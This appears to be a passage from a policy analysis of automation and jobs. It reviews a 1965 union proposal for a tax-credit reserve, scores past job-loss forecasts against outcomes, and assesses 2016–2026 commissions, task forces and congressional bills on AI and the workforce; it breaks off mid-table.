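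### Weinberg's tax credit reserve

The Auto Workers tried to extend the idea of an automation fund to companies without unions. Companies received a tax credit worth 7 percent of the cost of new equipment. The union proposed to the automation commission that a government trust fund hold half of each company's credit for five years, use it to help workers the company displaced, and return the rest. A paper dated December 3, 1965, which the union's economist Nat Weinberg later sent to Reuther, gives the details.

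The fund would raise a displaced worker's unemployment benefits to as much as 80 percent of former pay. If the worker took a lower-paid job, the fund could make up the whole difference between the old and new pay. The payments could last for as many years as the worker had been with the company, up to five. The fund could also compensate for weaker health and life insurance in the new job.

A hypothetical company buys about $14.3 million of equipment and earns a $1 million credit. It gets half immediately, and the other half goes into the reserve. Soon afterward it dismisses 50 people who had each worked there for four years and earned $6,000 a year. Each is unemployed for six months, with benefits worth 35 percent of former pay, and then takes a job at $5,000 a year.

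| Cost per worker | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Six months of unemployment | Half of ($4,800 − $2,100) | $1,350 |
| Three and a half years at lower pay | 3.5 × $1,000 | $3,500 |
| Total | | $4,850 |

The fund spends $242,500 on the 50 workers and returns the remaining $257,500 to the company. If the company had kept all 50, it would have got back the full $500,000, so the plan gives it an incentive to retrain people or wait for others to retire. The incentive is not very strong, because each dismissal costs the company $4,850 once but saves it $6,000 in wages every year.

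The incentive also stops when the reserve is empty, which in this example happens after about 103 dismissals. If the company dismissed 150 people, their benefits would cost $727,500. Interest earned on all companies' reserves would go toward the $227,500 shortfall, and the Treasury would pay the rest. This protects workers when a company makes very large cuts, but the company would pay nothing more for the last 47 dismissals.

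Weinberg's paper handled the question of cause better than trade assistance did. Weinberg wrote that officials could not practically tell whether technology had caused a particular job loss, so the fund would cover all permanent dismissals and layoffs that lasted longer than a set number of weeks.

The plan would work less well for AI. The credit applied to equipment, but many companies rent AI by subscription and would earn no credit on it. A company that lost its customers to an automated rival might have bought no equipment, so its reserve would be empty when its workers needed help. A modern version would need different funding, such as a charge on payroll or on spending for AI services.

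### The five questions

| Question | Trade assistance after 1974 | Armour fund | Dock agreement | Tax credit reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Labor Department and the states | Joint committee | Employers' association and union | The government, through a trust fund |
| Legal authority? | Trade Act of 1974 | Union contract | Union contract | A change to the tax code |
| Money? | Federal budget | Up to $500,000 from Armour | $29 million from employers | Half of each company's credit, then pooled interest and the Treasury |
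| Date or signal? | An approved petition | A plant closure | Retirement, or too little work because of machines | Permanent dismissal or a long layoff |
| Who checks? | GAO and outside evaluators | The joint committee | Employers and union | Nobody named |

Trade assistance had an agency, a law, money and a signal from the beginning, but it helped nobody for its first seven years. A program can have answers to all five questions and still depend on a signal that almost no worker can prove. The dock agreement's retirement benefit depended on a birth date and a service record, which the employers and the union already had.

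## Job-loss forecasts checked against what happened

The Armour fund could wait for a plant to close before it helped anyone, but a government that wants to set aside money or training places in advance has to rely on forecasts. Both frightening and reassuring forecasts have a poor record. Several famous forecasts named deadlines that have now passed.

### Herbert Simon's deadlines

In the 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote some of the first AI programs, which proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles. Encouraged by this success, Simon said in a 1957 lecture written with Newell that machines would "in a visible future" handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) notes that they expected extreme changes within about ten years, including a computer becoming world chess champion. A computer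 first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after the deadline.

Simon's later forecasts covered all work. In a 1960 essay quoted in Langlois's *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), he predicted that machines would be technically able to take over every human function in organizations in "much less than twenty-five years". His best-known forecast was that machines would be capable of "any work a man can do" within twenty years. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) dates that sentence to 1956, but AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an online record of AI predictions, traces it to his 1965 book, *The shape of automation for men and management*. Simon was wrong on either date, since computers in 1985 could keep accounts but could not hold a conversation or clean a hotel room.

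Simon did not expect this to cause mass unemployment. He argued that employers would use machines where the machines had the greatest advantage over people. If computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, companies would employ relatively fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. Langlois thinks the essay's predictions about work held up much better than Simon's predictions about AI.

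Simon was also too optimistic about incomes. In a review quoted by Akst, the economist Robert Heilbroner mocked Simon's idea that the average family would earn $28,000 a year, in 1966 dollars, after the turn of the century. Heilbroner doubted that people could find uses for so much. The actual average in 2000 was about $66,000, or about $12,000 in 1966 dollars, so his doubt has not yet been tested at the income he had in mind.

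### British forecasts and *The End of Work*

The gloomiest British forecasts of 1978–79 put future unemployment at 3 to 5 million. In their 1979 book *The Collapse of Work*, Clive Jenkins and Barrie Sherman, officials of a white-collar union, based their forecast on the jobs that microelectronics could do. They expected about 5 million unemployed by the end of the century if Britain adopted the technology and up to 5.5 million if it did not. In 2000, between 1 and 1.6 million people were unemployed, depending on the measure.

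The lower forecast of 3 million unemployed looked correct in January 1982, but weak demand had caused most of the rise. A forecast can therefore match the total even if it is wrong about the cause, and a government that relied on this one would have prepared for job losses from automation when the main problem was weak demand.

The American writer Jeremy Rifkin published *The End of Work* in 1995, after a recovery in which employment had been slow to grow. He collected examples of layoffs and new machines, and concluded that more than 90 million of the country's 124 million jobs were potentially vulnerable. That figure had no deadline, but the book also contained two forecasts that did:

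- Within a decade, less than 12 percent of American workers would be in factories. This was correct, since manufacturing had about 11 percent of payroll jobs in 2005.
- By 2020, less than 2 percent of the world's workers would be in factories. The actual share was about 14 percent.

The two results are connected, because American companies had moved some of their factory work to other countries. Total American payroll employment grew from about 117 million jobs in 1995 to 151 million in 2019. It is too early to check Rifkin's longer-term forecast that blue-collar work would disappear by the middle decades of this century.

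### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten, according to The New Republic. He reasoned that AI was rapidly getting better at recognizing images. The economist Gans, who was present, distinguishes Hinton's prediction from his advice, and the two turned out differently.

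The prediction was partly right, since AI-supported breast screening found more cancers in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women and cut the work of reading the scans by 44 percent. But the advice was wrong, as the number of active American radiologists has grown by about 10 percent in ten years, according to an economist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average pay was $571,000 in 2025, and employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology employment to grow by 5 percent from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations.

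Radiologists not only read scans but also advise other doctors, monitor patients and perform procedures. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, and that caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made imaging faster and cheaper. In 2025 Hinton acknowledged that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

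The advice may have done some harm. The doctor who wrote the article in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. Hospitals cannot quickly replace them, since a radiology residency often lasts five or six years.

### What the 47 percent estimate measured

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that about 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of computerization. They reached this figure in four steps:

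1. With other machine learning researchers, they labeled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. The question was whether the best computer-controlled equipment could do the job's tasks if it had enough data.
2. They described each occupation with nine scores from a government database, for qualities such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They had chosen qualities that machines found hard to match.
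3. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical model that learned how the labels varied with the scores. It then gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.
4. They added up all the jobs in occupations with a probability above 70 percent.

Slides by Osborne describe how the researchers tested the model. They repeatedly split the 70 occupations at random into two halves, trained the model on one half, and had it predict the labels of the other. Given one occupation labeled automatable and one labeled not automatable, the model ranked the automatable one higher about nine times in ten. This shows that the model could reproduce the researchers' opinions, but not that those opinions were correct. The model also did not always match them. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions from Artificial Intelligence* notes that the model gave restaurant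 servers a 94 percent chance of automation, although the researchers had labeled them as not automatable.

The 47 percent was the share of jobs in occupations with an estimated probability of automation above 70 percent, though many readers took it as a forecast of job losses. An occupation at 71 percent added all its jobs to the total, and one at 69 percent added none. Frey and Osborne suggested that automation might be possible in "perhaps a decade or two", but they set no deadline and did not estimate how many employers would buy the machines. Checking the estimate against actual job losses therefore requires assuming a deadline and a rate of adoption.

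In 2016 the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated that only 9 percent of jobs were at high risk of automation, both in the United States and on average across 21 OECD countries. They used a survey of what individual workers did, because people with the same job title often have different tasks. For example, Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent probability of automation, but about three-quarters of the clerks in the survey did some teamwork or face-to-face work.

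The task-based method is better, but the contrast between 47 and 9 percent exaggerates the disagreement. Both studies used the 70 percent threshold, and the task-based method moved many jobs somewhat below it, so they no longer counted. A later OECD study estimated that 14 percent of jobs were at high risk and that another 32 percent would change substantially. All three estimates started from the same 70 expert labels or similar ones, and none measured actual job losses.

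### Occupations said to be at risk

In a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel examined 27 occupations that well-known works on automation had used as examples. Together they made up about a fifth of all American jobs. He compared their actual growth with the Bureau's earlier projections.

| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +22% | +49% |
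| Heavy truck drivers | +13% | +9% |
| Cashiers | +4% | +3% |
| News analysts, reporters and journalists | −6% | −28% |
| Computer programmers | −3% | −41% |
| Telemarketers | −11% | −51% |
| All 27 occupations | +7.8% | +7.5% |
| All occupations in the economy | +10.1% | +6.6% |

As a group, the supposedly threatened occupations grew slightly faster than the economy. Handel also showed that the predicted collapse would be unusual. To shrink 44 percent in two decades, an occupation must shrink 25 percent in each. Only 15 percent of occupations, which held 9 percent of the jobs, shrank that fast from 1999 to 2018.

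The total was accurate, but the forecasts for some occupations were far off. The Bureau expected programmers and telemarketers to decline only slightly, but both lost more than 40 percent of their jobs. Some of the programmers' loss reflects a shift toward the title "software developer," but people in a few of these occupations still needed a warning that they did not get from the projections. The data also end before companies began using large language models, so they can test the forecasts of the 2010s but not forecasts about current AI.

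### The 1966 projections for 1975

The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress made a reassuring forecast that can also be checked. At its request, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 1975 employment from past trends and known new technology. The commission told the Bureau to assume that demand would keep growing, and the projections assumed 3 percent unemployment. The Bureau projected that 88.7 million people would have jobs, 18.3 million more than in 1964.

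About 85 million did. Part of the gap arose because the government stopped counting 14- and 15-year-olds in 1967. Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, evaluated a closely related set of projections for 1960 to 1975. The Bureau had expected employment to grow by 33 percent, and it grew by 31 percent. Rosenthal, who headed the office that makes the projections, called this very accurate.

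That accuracy was partly luck. The Bureau had assumed 2.7 million unemployed, but there were 7.8 million in 1975, the worst year of a deep recession. The Bureau also underestimated the civilian labor force, because more women joined it than expected and the armed forces shrank. The two errors partly canceled out, and the employment figure would have been about twice as far off if the Bureau had known how large the labor force would be.

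The commission had hedged by writing that any upward creep in unemployment would be "the fault of public policy", so its 3 percent figure rested on an assumption about how well governments would manage demand. But anyone who used that figure to budget for unemployment benefits in 1975 would have prepared for about a third of the people who needed them.

The commission also claimed that total demand for less skilled workers would not decrease by 1975. The table compares the main groups, in millions of workers.

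| Group | 1964 | Projected for 1975 | Actual 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operatives, mostly in factories | 12.9 | 14.8 | 12.9 |
| Laborers, except in farming and mining | 3.6 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Service workers | 9.3 | 12.5 | 11.7 |
| Farmers and farmworkers | 4.4 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Total | 30.2 | 34.5 | 31.6 |

The claim was correct even in a recession year, although these groups include some skilled people, such as police officers. But the increase was only a third of what the Bureau had projected, and it came almost entirely from service jobs. The expected 2 million extra jobs for operatives did not appear. The recession explains about half of that shortfall, since there had been 13.9 million operatives in 1974. The figures also don't cover pay, so they cannot show whether a former factory worker earned as much in a service job.

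### Where the forecasts went wrong

Forecasters tended to assume that current economic conditions would last. Like the 1964 memorandum, the British forecasts and *The End of Work* appeared when jobs were scarce and treated much of the scarcity as a permanent trend. The Bureau made the opposite error during a boom, when it assumed 3 percent unemployment partly because the rate had been falling for years.

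Several forecasters also assumed that employers would adopt a machine as soon as it could do a task. In radiology, payment rules and the job's other tasks kept radiologists employed. But adoption can be faster than experts expect. The Bureau's analysts had identified most of the machines that would displace telephone operators, weavers and knitters, but underestimated their effect. They projected that the number of telephone operators would grow by 27 percent between 1960 and 1975, but it fell by 3 percent.

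New demand is harder to foresee than new machines. The Bureau expected the number of bank tellers to double between 1960 and 1975, but it nearly tripled. Carey and Kasunic (1982) found the same error in the projections for 1980, when there were many more cashier and teller jobs than the Bureau had expected, despite talk of a "cashless society". But after about 2010 the number of tellers fell by more than a third as customers began to bank by phone, so new demand postponed the loss for decades but did not prevent it.

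The Bureau's most persistent mistake was to assume that growth would continue. Of the 76 occupations that analysts could check for 1975, 16 had shrunk, and the Bureau had foreseen only five of those declines. For 1984–95, Rosenthal counted 96 occupations that moved in the opposite direction from the projection, and 80 of them had declined. He thought the Bureau had been reluctant to project declines. It later became more willing, projecting declines in 125 occupations for 1996–2006, compared with 39 for 1984–95. The missed declines barely affected the national total, but they concerned the workers a retraining program would need to find.

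### Jobs and AI in 2026

By early 2026 AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States, where the jobless rate was still below 5 percent. In 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of occupations had changed only slightly faster since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 than in earlier periods of new technology. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some companies, including Snap and Block, have cited AI when laying off thousands of people. But companies can have reasons to prefer that explanation.

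The evidence on entry-level hiring is more worrying. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University studied payroll records covering millions of American workers. Among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment had fallen 13 percent since late 2022 relative to the least exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations was stable or growing. The decline was concentrated where AI mainly replaced tasks, and it remained when the researchers compared workers within the same company.

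Other causes probably contributed. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Unemployment among recent graduates had also risen above the national rate before ChatGPT appeared. The Stanford result is still the kind of early sign that would not show up in national totals, because employers can reduce hiring for years before they dismiss anyone.

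In May 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a stronger forecast, warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He has since argued that AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. It is too early to score the warning because the forecast period runs to 2030. Scoring it will also be hard unless somebody defines which jobs count as entry-level and establishes how many there were at the start.

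The failed forecasts of Simon and Rifkin are good reasons to doubt any forecast that gives a precise date, but weak evidence about what AI can do now. Simon was wrong because the machines he expected did not exist in 1985. Current AI models can write working software, analyze long documents and carry out multi-step tasks on a computer with little supervision. Anyone who cites Simon's failure to dismiss these models has to show that they share the limits of the earlier machines.

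Workers adjusted well in the past partly because they moved to tasks that machines could not do as cheaply. An economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez drew a reassuring lesson from radiology, but only for a world in which AI cannot do every task in a job. If AI could also do the new tasks more cheaply, workers might be displaced as horses were in Leontief's comparison.

In that case, Simon's argument about relative advantage still gives a reason to expect that people will have something useful to do, but it does not guarantee them a wage they can live on. If AI can handle employee complaints as well as a person does, at a cost of $3 an hour, people might still find such work, but no employer would pay them much more than $3 an hour for it.

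### Using a range of forecasts

The Bureau of Labor Statistics used to publish high-growth and low-growth projections alongside its main one. Rosenthal explains that it stopped with the 1996–2006 set because few people used them and some misread them as the upper and lower limits of what could happen. Each projection rested on different assumptions about the economy. A policymaker comparing AI forecasts should ask what each one assumes about ability, adoption and demand, since two forecasters may agree about the technology and disagree only about how fast companies will buy it.

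Budgeting for the average of the forecasts would be a mistake. Suppose three forecasters expect AI to put an extra 200,000, 1 million and 5 million people out of work in three years, and support costs $20,000 a person. The government would need $4 billion, $20 billion or $100 billion, depending on who is right. The average, about $41 billion, is about twice what the middle case requires and less than half of what the worst case requires. The government could instead provide $4 billion now and pass a law that releases more if unemployment crosses stated thresholds, so that it would not have to decide in advance which forecast to believe.

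Some decisions cannot wait until a threshold is reached. A country that trains too few doctors will need many years to correct the mistake, but it can expand or cancel a short course within months. Officials should demand stronger evidence before closing a long training program than before adding a short one. They should also track job vacancies and the hiring of young people in particular occupations, because official projections have often missed declines in those occupations.

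## Commissions on AI and work since 2016

On December 20, 2016, President Obama's advisers published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, which combined Frey and Osborne's estimates with data on pay. They calculated that 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour were at high risk of automation, compared with 4 percent of jobs paying more than $40. Ten years later, the concern has shifted from low-paid workers to educated young people looking for their first office job.

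The advisers wanted stronger unemployment insurance, more training, and wage insurance for people who had to take lower-paid jobs. They calculated that a sixfold increase in training money would match Germany's spending as a share of national income and retrain another 2.5 million people a year. They wrote that the country would probably need a more aggressive response if AI displaced far more people than earlier technologies had, but they gave no number at which that response should begin.

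Obama left office a month later. In March 2017 the new treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that the loss of American jobs to AI was "not even on our radar screen" and was 50 to 100 years away. President Trump's first budget would have cut the Labor Department's funding by about a fifth, but Congress refused most of the cuts. In 2018 Trump created a council on training and asked companies to pledge training opportunities. They pledged more than 16 million over several years but did not have to show that any were new. His administration promoted training, as the report had recommended, but left most of it to employers and did not take up wage insurance.

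### California, 2019–21

Governor Gavin Newsom created California's Future of Work Commission in August 2019. Its chairs were Mary Kay Henry, president of the Service Employees International Union, and James Manyika, who ran the research institute of the consulting firm McKinsey. The members included other union leaders, business executives, state legislators and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li. They reported in March 2021, after a year of the pandemic, and set five broad goals for 2030:

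- a job for everyone who wants to work
- an end to working poverty
- benefits that suit people who change jobs often or work for themselves
- more jobs of good quality
- preparation for shocks from technology and climate change

California has since raised pay in some of its worst-paid industries. Under laws passed in 2023, large fast-food chains have had to pay at least $20 an hour since April 2024, and the minimum for many health care workers is rising in stages to $25. Henry's union had campaigned for higher fast-food wages since 2012, so the state might well have passed the fast-food law without the commission.

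California seems far from meeting the first two goals. Its unemployment rate was about 5.5 percent in 2025, among the highest of any state. Poverty in the state, by the Census Bureau's broader measure, rose from about 11 percent in 2021 to about 19 percent in 2023, mainly because pandemic aid ended. That measure includes people who do not work, but the increase is no evidence that working poverty is disappearing.

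### The task force of SCSP and NVIDIA

In October 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) announced the first of the two large American efforts of 2026, a task force with NVIDIA. SCSP is a nonprofit founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and NVIDIA makes the chips that train and run most advanced AI. Schmidt and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had directed their organizations to set up the task force. Neither that announcement nor the later one naming the members gave a budget.

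SCSP (2026) named eleven people to the task force in March. The four co-chairs are SCSP president Ylli Bajraktari, NVIDIA co-founder Chris Malachowsky, Republican senator Mike Rounds, and Democratic senator Mark Warner. The other seven include OpenAI's head of policy for the United States and Canada, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, and Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary. No member comes from a union. The task force has no legal powers, so it cannot demand documents or require anyone to respond to its report.

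SCSP published the task force's preliminary findings in May as *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). The task force argued that employment and productivity statistics arrive too late to show how AI is changing work, and that AI changes tasks before it eliminates occupations. It promised to make policy recommendations later in the year.

The final report, SCSP's *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, was due in October and came out in December. It makes 19 recommendations: one on labor data, three on access to AI, six on education, and nine on helping workers adapt and sharing the gains. One of its ten main findings, which was not on the May list, is that governments should set thresholds for labor-market data in advance and expand support for workers when the data cross them.

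The proposal on data is among the most definite. The Labor Department would lead a partnership to combine figures from companies, states and schools, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics would run it. The measures for workers are broader. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* lists paid residencies for people starting a career, changes to unemployment insurance, relocation support, training accounts that workers keep when they change jobs, and adjustment assistance specifically for AI. The last of these would revive trade assistance's problem of proving why a job disappeared.

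An "AI Prosperity Fund" would help pay for training and for workers' moves between jobs. Its money might come from existing workforce funds, the AI industry or other government revenue, but EconoTimes reports that the task force specified neither an amount nor a mechanism. The task force wants its policies "designed or implemented" within 12 to 24 months, so an agency could meet the deadline by designing a program without implementing it.

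### The Raimondo–Ryan commission

Raimondo also co-chairs the second effort, with Paul Ryan, a former Republican speaker of the House. Two think tanks, the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the more liberal Urban Institute, host it. They launched it on June 11, 2026, and named 20 commissioners in September (City Colleges of Chicago press release, *AEI Urban Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce*, 2026).

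The commissioners include Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, and Joshua Bolten, who runs the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives. Others lead colleges, foundations and training organizations. The only union president is Claude Cummings Jr. of the Communications Workers. His predecessor Joseph Beirne sat on the automation commission of 1966 with two other union leaders. None of the 20 commissioners works for a chip maker or a leading AI developer, according to the affiliations in the press release.

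The Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce has no legal powers either. It plans to learn from listening sessions, worker panels and visits to employers, and its research team covers subjects from AI technology to social insurance. It will publish "policy playbooks" before a final report in 2027. On its website, it invites donations from foundations, companies and individuals, and says it wants to influence the next presidential platforms while candidates are still writing them.

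The playbooks are to cover several possible futures for AI, which sensibly avoids relying on one forecast. But officials will also need a way to tell which future is happening, and each playbook will have to assign each task to someone.

At the launch, Raimondo said that Americans should prosper through "dignified work" and not through a universal basic income, as Broadband Breakfast's *Up to 50 Million Jobs Could Be Vulnerable to AI* (2026) reported. That goal is reasonable if most people can still find work, but a commission preparing for several futures should also consider one in which most people can't.

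Raimondo and Brynjolfsson belong to both efforts. According to StateScoop, Raimondo also leads RAISE US, a program to prepare employers and workers for AI, with another task force member, former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb. Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, also on the task force, chaired the committee that produced the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), which Congress had ordered. Michael Strain, one of the Raimondo–Ryan commissioners, was on that committee too. The shared members bring experience, but any agreement among the reports will be weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

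### Six bills in Congress

Members of Congress introduced six bills on AI's effects on jobs between March 2025 and March 2026, according to *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a June 2026 brief from the AI policy research organization GovAI. Several have sponsors from both parties. None had become law by the start of December 2026, and any that Congress does not pass before its two-year term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

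| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Make companies and federal agencies report layoffs due to AI |
| Workforce of the Future Act | Order reports on AI and jobs from three departments, and support computing education |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Improve labor statistics and forecasts |
| AI Workforce Training Act | Give employers a tax credit for training staff in AI |
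| Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act | Fund training for workers whom automation may displace |
| Economy of the Future Commission Act | Create an official commission |

Most of these bills would collect information or pay for training, and none focuses on income for people who have lost their jobs. GovAI doubts that companies can reliably say which layoffs AI caused. It also doubts that pilots, grants and tax credits could grow fast enough if AI displaced people quickly. It still considers the bills useful first steps. They would cost little if the fears proved exaggerated, and better data would help whatever happened.

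The most original proposal is the PREPARE Act's plan for two kinds of prizes, described in Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025). The National Institute of Standards and Technology would spend $7 million over five years on tests of which tasks AI can automate, and the National Science Foundation would reward accurate short-term forecasts about AI and work. A forecasting contest would require entrants to set deadlines, which many earlier forecasts lacked.

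Witnesses at a Senate hearing mostly supported the bill's plans for better data. One of them, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center, asked for common definitions of AI adoption so that lawmakers could "compare apples to apples" (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Aims to Map AI’s Impact on US Workforce*). The economist Liya Palagashvili testified that work may be moving from employees to independent contractors in the fields most exposed to AI. If so, a law that counts only layoffs would miss part of the change, because a company can hire a contractor without dismissing anyone.

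Later proposals were larger. In June, two House members released a 269-page draft that would affect how companies handle layoffs, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*. In the autumn, senators introduced bills to extend unemployment benefits and to make the AI industry fund help for workers.

### The bill for an official commission

Warner and Rounds introduced the sixth bill on March 11, 2026, the day after SCSP named them as co-chairs of its task force. The U.S. Senate's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026) would create a commission inside the legislative branch with ten voting members, four from Congress and six outside experts. Party leaders would choose them, and the experts would have to know about AI, education, retraining or taxation. Unlike the 1964 law, the bill does not reserve seats for labor or business.

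The commission would have powers that the private groups lack. It could subpoena witnesses and documents, and federal agencies would have to give it information. The secretaries of the treasury, commerce, labor and education would each have to assess its final report within 60 days. But Congress would not have to vote on any recommendation, and the commission would dissolve 120 days after reporting.

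The bill provides $5.25 million for the new commission. The 1964 law authorized up to $1 million, which is worth more than $10 million today, or about twice as much. The new commission would have only seven months from the bill's passage to estimate how AI will change employment over five and ten years in each of about 1,000 industries, and to state its confidence in each estimate. It might not meet until the end of the second month. Even the Bureau of Labor Statistics, with its permanent staff, has struggled with projections this detailed.

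A House version followed in April, sponsored by two Democrats and one Republican. The House sent it to five committees, according to LegiScan's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026).

### The Labor Department

The executive branch can study AI and jobs without a commission, but its work has changed with each president. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Labor Department to report on whether unemployment insurance and other programs could support workers displaced by AI. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Under his own AI Action Plan, released that July, the department is to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub to study the labor market and plan for different scenarios. The department is also to use some existing funds for rapid retraining.

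The department has since encouraged states to spend federal training money on AI skills, and in February 2026 it published a framework for teaching them. These measures mostly help people use AI at work. In December the SCSP task force found that the country still lacked an up-to-date view of AI's effects, so the research hub has not yet solved the measurement problem.

Its data partnership would depend on public trust in the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the Bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, after a weak jobs report. In mid-2026 he chose Keith Sonderling, then acting secretary, to lead the Labor Department permanently. *Trump taps acting Secretary Sonderling to lead DOL* (Tornone, 2026) describes him as a supporter of business-friendly rules and of programs that encourage employers to audit themselves.

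### Britain and Germany

In January 2026 the British government set up an AI and the Future of Work Unit to monitor AI's effects on jobs and advise ministers, with help from a panel of employers, academics and trade unionists. Unlike a temporary commission, the unit can keep working after it publishes a report, but ministers can close it.

The unit is part of a wider program that is mostly about skills. The one-year progress report on the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* says that more than one million AI courses have been delivered, toward a target of training 10 million workers by 2030. One person can take several courses, so the number of people trained may be smaller. The figure also does not show how many of those people needed a new job or found one.

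Germany's parliament ran an inquiry into AI from 2018 to 2020, with 19 legislators and 19 outside experts. In 2021 parliament gave works councils, which employees elect to represent them inside a company, the right to call in an outside expert when their employer introduces AI. The labor ministry had promoted this change, so the inquiry was not solely responsible for it. The law gives workers some influence over how a company uses AI, but it does not provide income if they lose their jobs.

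### The five questions

The table leaves out the Raimondo–Ryan commission, which is still preparing its playbooks.

| Effort | Who acts? | Legal authority? | Money? | Date or signal? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House report, 2016 | Congress and federal agencies | Mostly new laws | An example of higher training funds | None | Nobody named |
| California, 2021 | The state, employers and others | Mostly new state laws | No overall sum | 2030 | Nobody with power over the others |
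| SCSP–NVIDIA task force, 2026 | Labor Department for data; often partnerships for the rest | Existing agencies, and new laws for benefits | No amount for the main fund | 12–24 months, and triggers for worker support | New data would track the labor market, not the recommendations |
| Bill for an official commission | The commission advises and Congress decides | Subpoenas, for evidence only | $5.25 million for the inquiry | 13 months | Four departments assess the report |
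| British skills program and unit | Ministers, with industry | Existing powers | Public and company money for courses | 2030 | The government's own progress reports |

The task force comes closest to a plan for displaced workers, although funding is its weakest point. It has a timetable, accepts the need for triggers and names an agency for at least one task.

### Does it matter that a chip maker is a sponsor?

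SCSP says the partnership combines NVIDIA's understanding of the technology with its own understanding of policy. In its preliminary findings, SCSP added that it had recruited members from the institutions that "will need to act". That could help, because a data partnership will work only if companies reveal how they use AI, and a task force that includes NVIDIA and OpenAI may be better able to persuade them than a panel of professors.

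Critics raised the opposite concern about SCSP's predecessor, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official body that Schmidt chaired and Bajraktari managed. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt had invested in AI companies while leading it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued the commission over its secrecy, and a federal court ruled that it had to open its meetings and records to the public, which a private task force does not have to do.

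NVIDIA's co-founder is a co-chair, and the company sells more chips when more people use AI. Three of the 19 recommendations would widen access to AI, including through subsidized accounts and usage credits for students and small businesses. These may be good ideas, but they would also bring NVIDIA's customers more business. IBM's Thomas Watson Jr. withdrew from the 1966 commission's recommendations on computers because of a similar business interest.

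The findings themselves show less sign of bias. In May the task force reported pressure on entry-level jobs, and by December it called the evidence mixed, a change that suits NVIDIA, which profits from AI. But the task force had already described AI's role as debated in May, and economists with no tie to NVIDIA also disagree about it. The task force also proposed triggers and assistance for workers displaced by AI, which a sponsor worried only about AI's reputation might have preferred to omit.

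The task force's funding proposals are more open to suspicion. It listed revenue from the AI industry as one possible source for its fund but did not say who would pay or how much. A Senate bill from September 2026 is more exact. In statements collected in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026), one supporter praised the bill's "admirably detailed revenue proposals" for making companies that profit from AI help displaced workers. Raimondo also endorsed the bill, so at least one task force member was willing to go further in public. The vagueness does not prove that NVIDIA influenced the text, because the 1966 commission, which had no corporate sponsor, also failed to choose a cost for its income floor. Still, a union member might have pressed the task force to say who would pay and how much.

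Warner and Rounds wrote a stricter rule into their own bill. It would bar party leaders from appointing anyone with a personal or financial interest in the official commission's work, and bar the commission from accepting gifts of money. The rule would probably exclude Malachowsky, who chairs the task force with the two senators. But the bill would also exempt the official commission from the open-meetings and public-records laws that the court had applied to Schmidt's, so the public might learn little about how its members reached their conclusions.

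## Why the efforts stalled, tested against commissions that succeeded

Warner and Rounds want Congress to create an official commission on work and technology, sixty years after the automation commission reported. Its chances of success depend partly on why the earlier efforts achieved so little. Six explanations fit at least some of the cases, and each implies a prediction that we can check against the record.

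| Explanation | What should be true if it is right |
|---|---|
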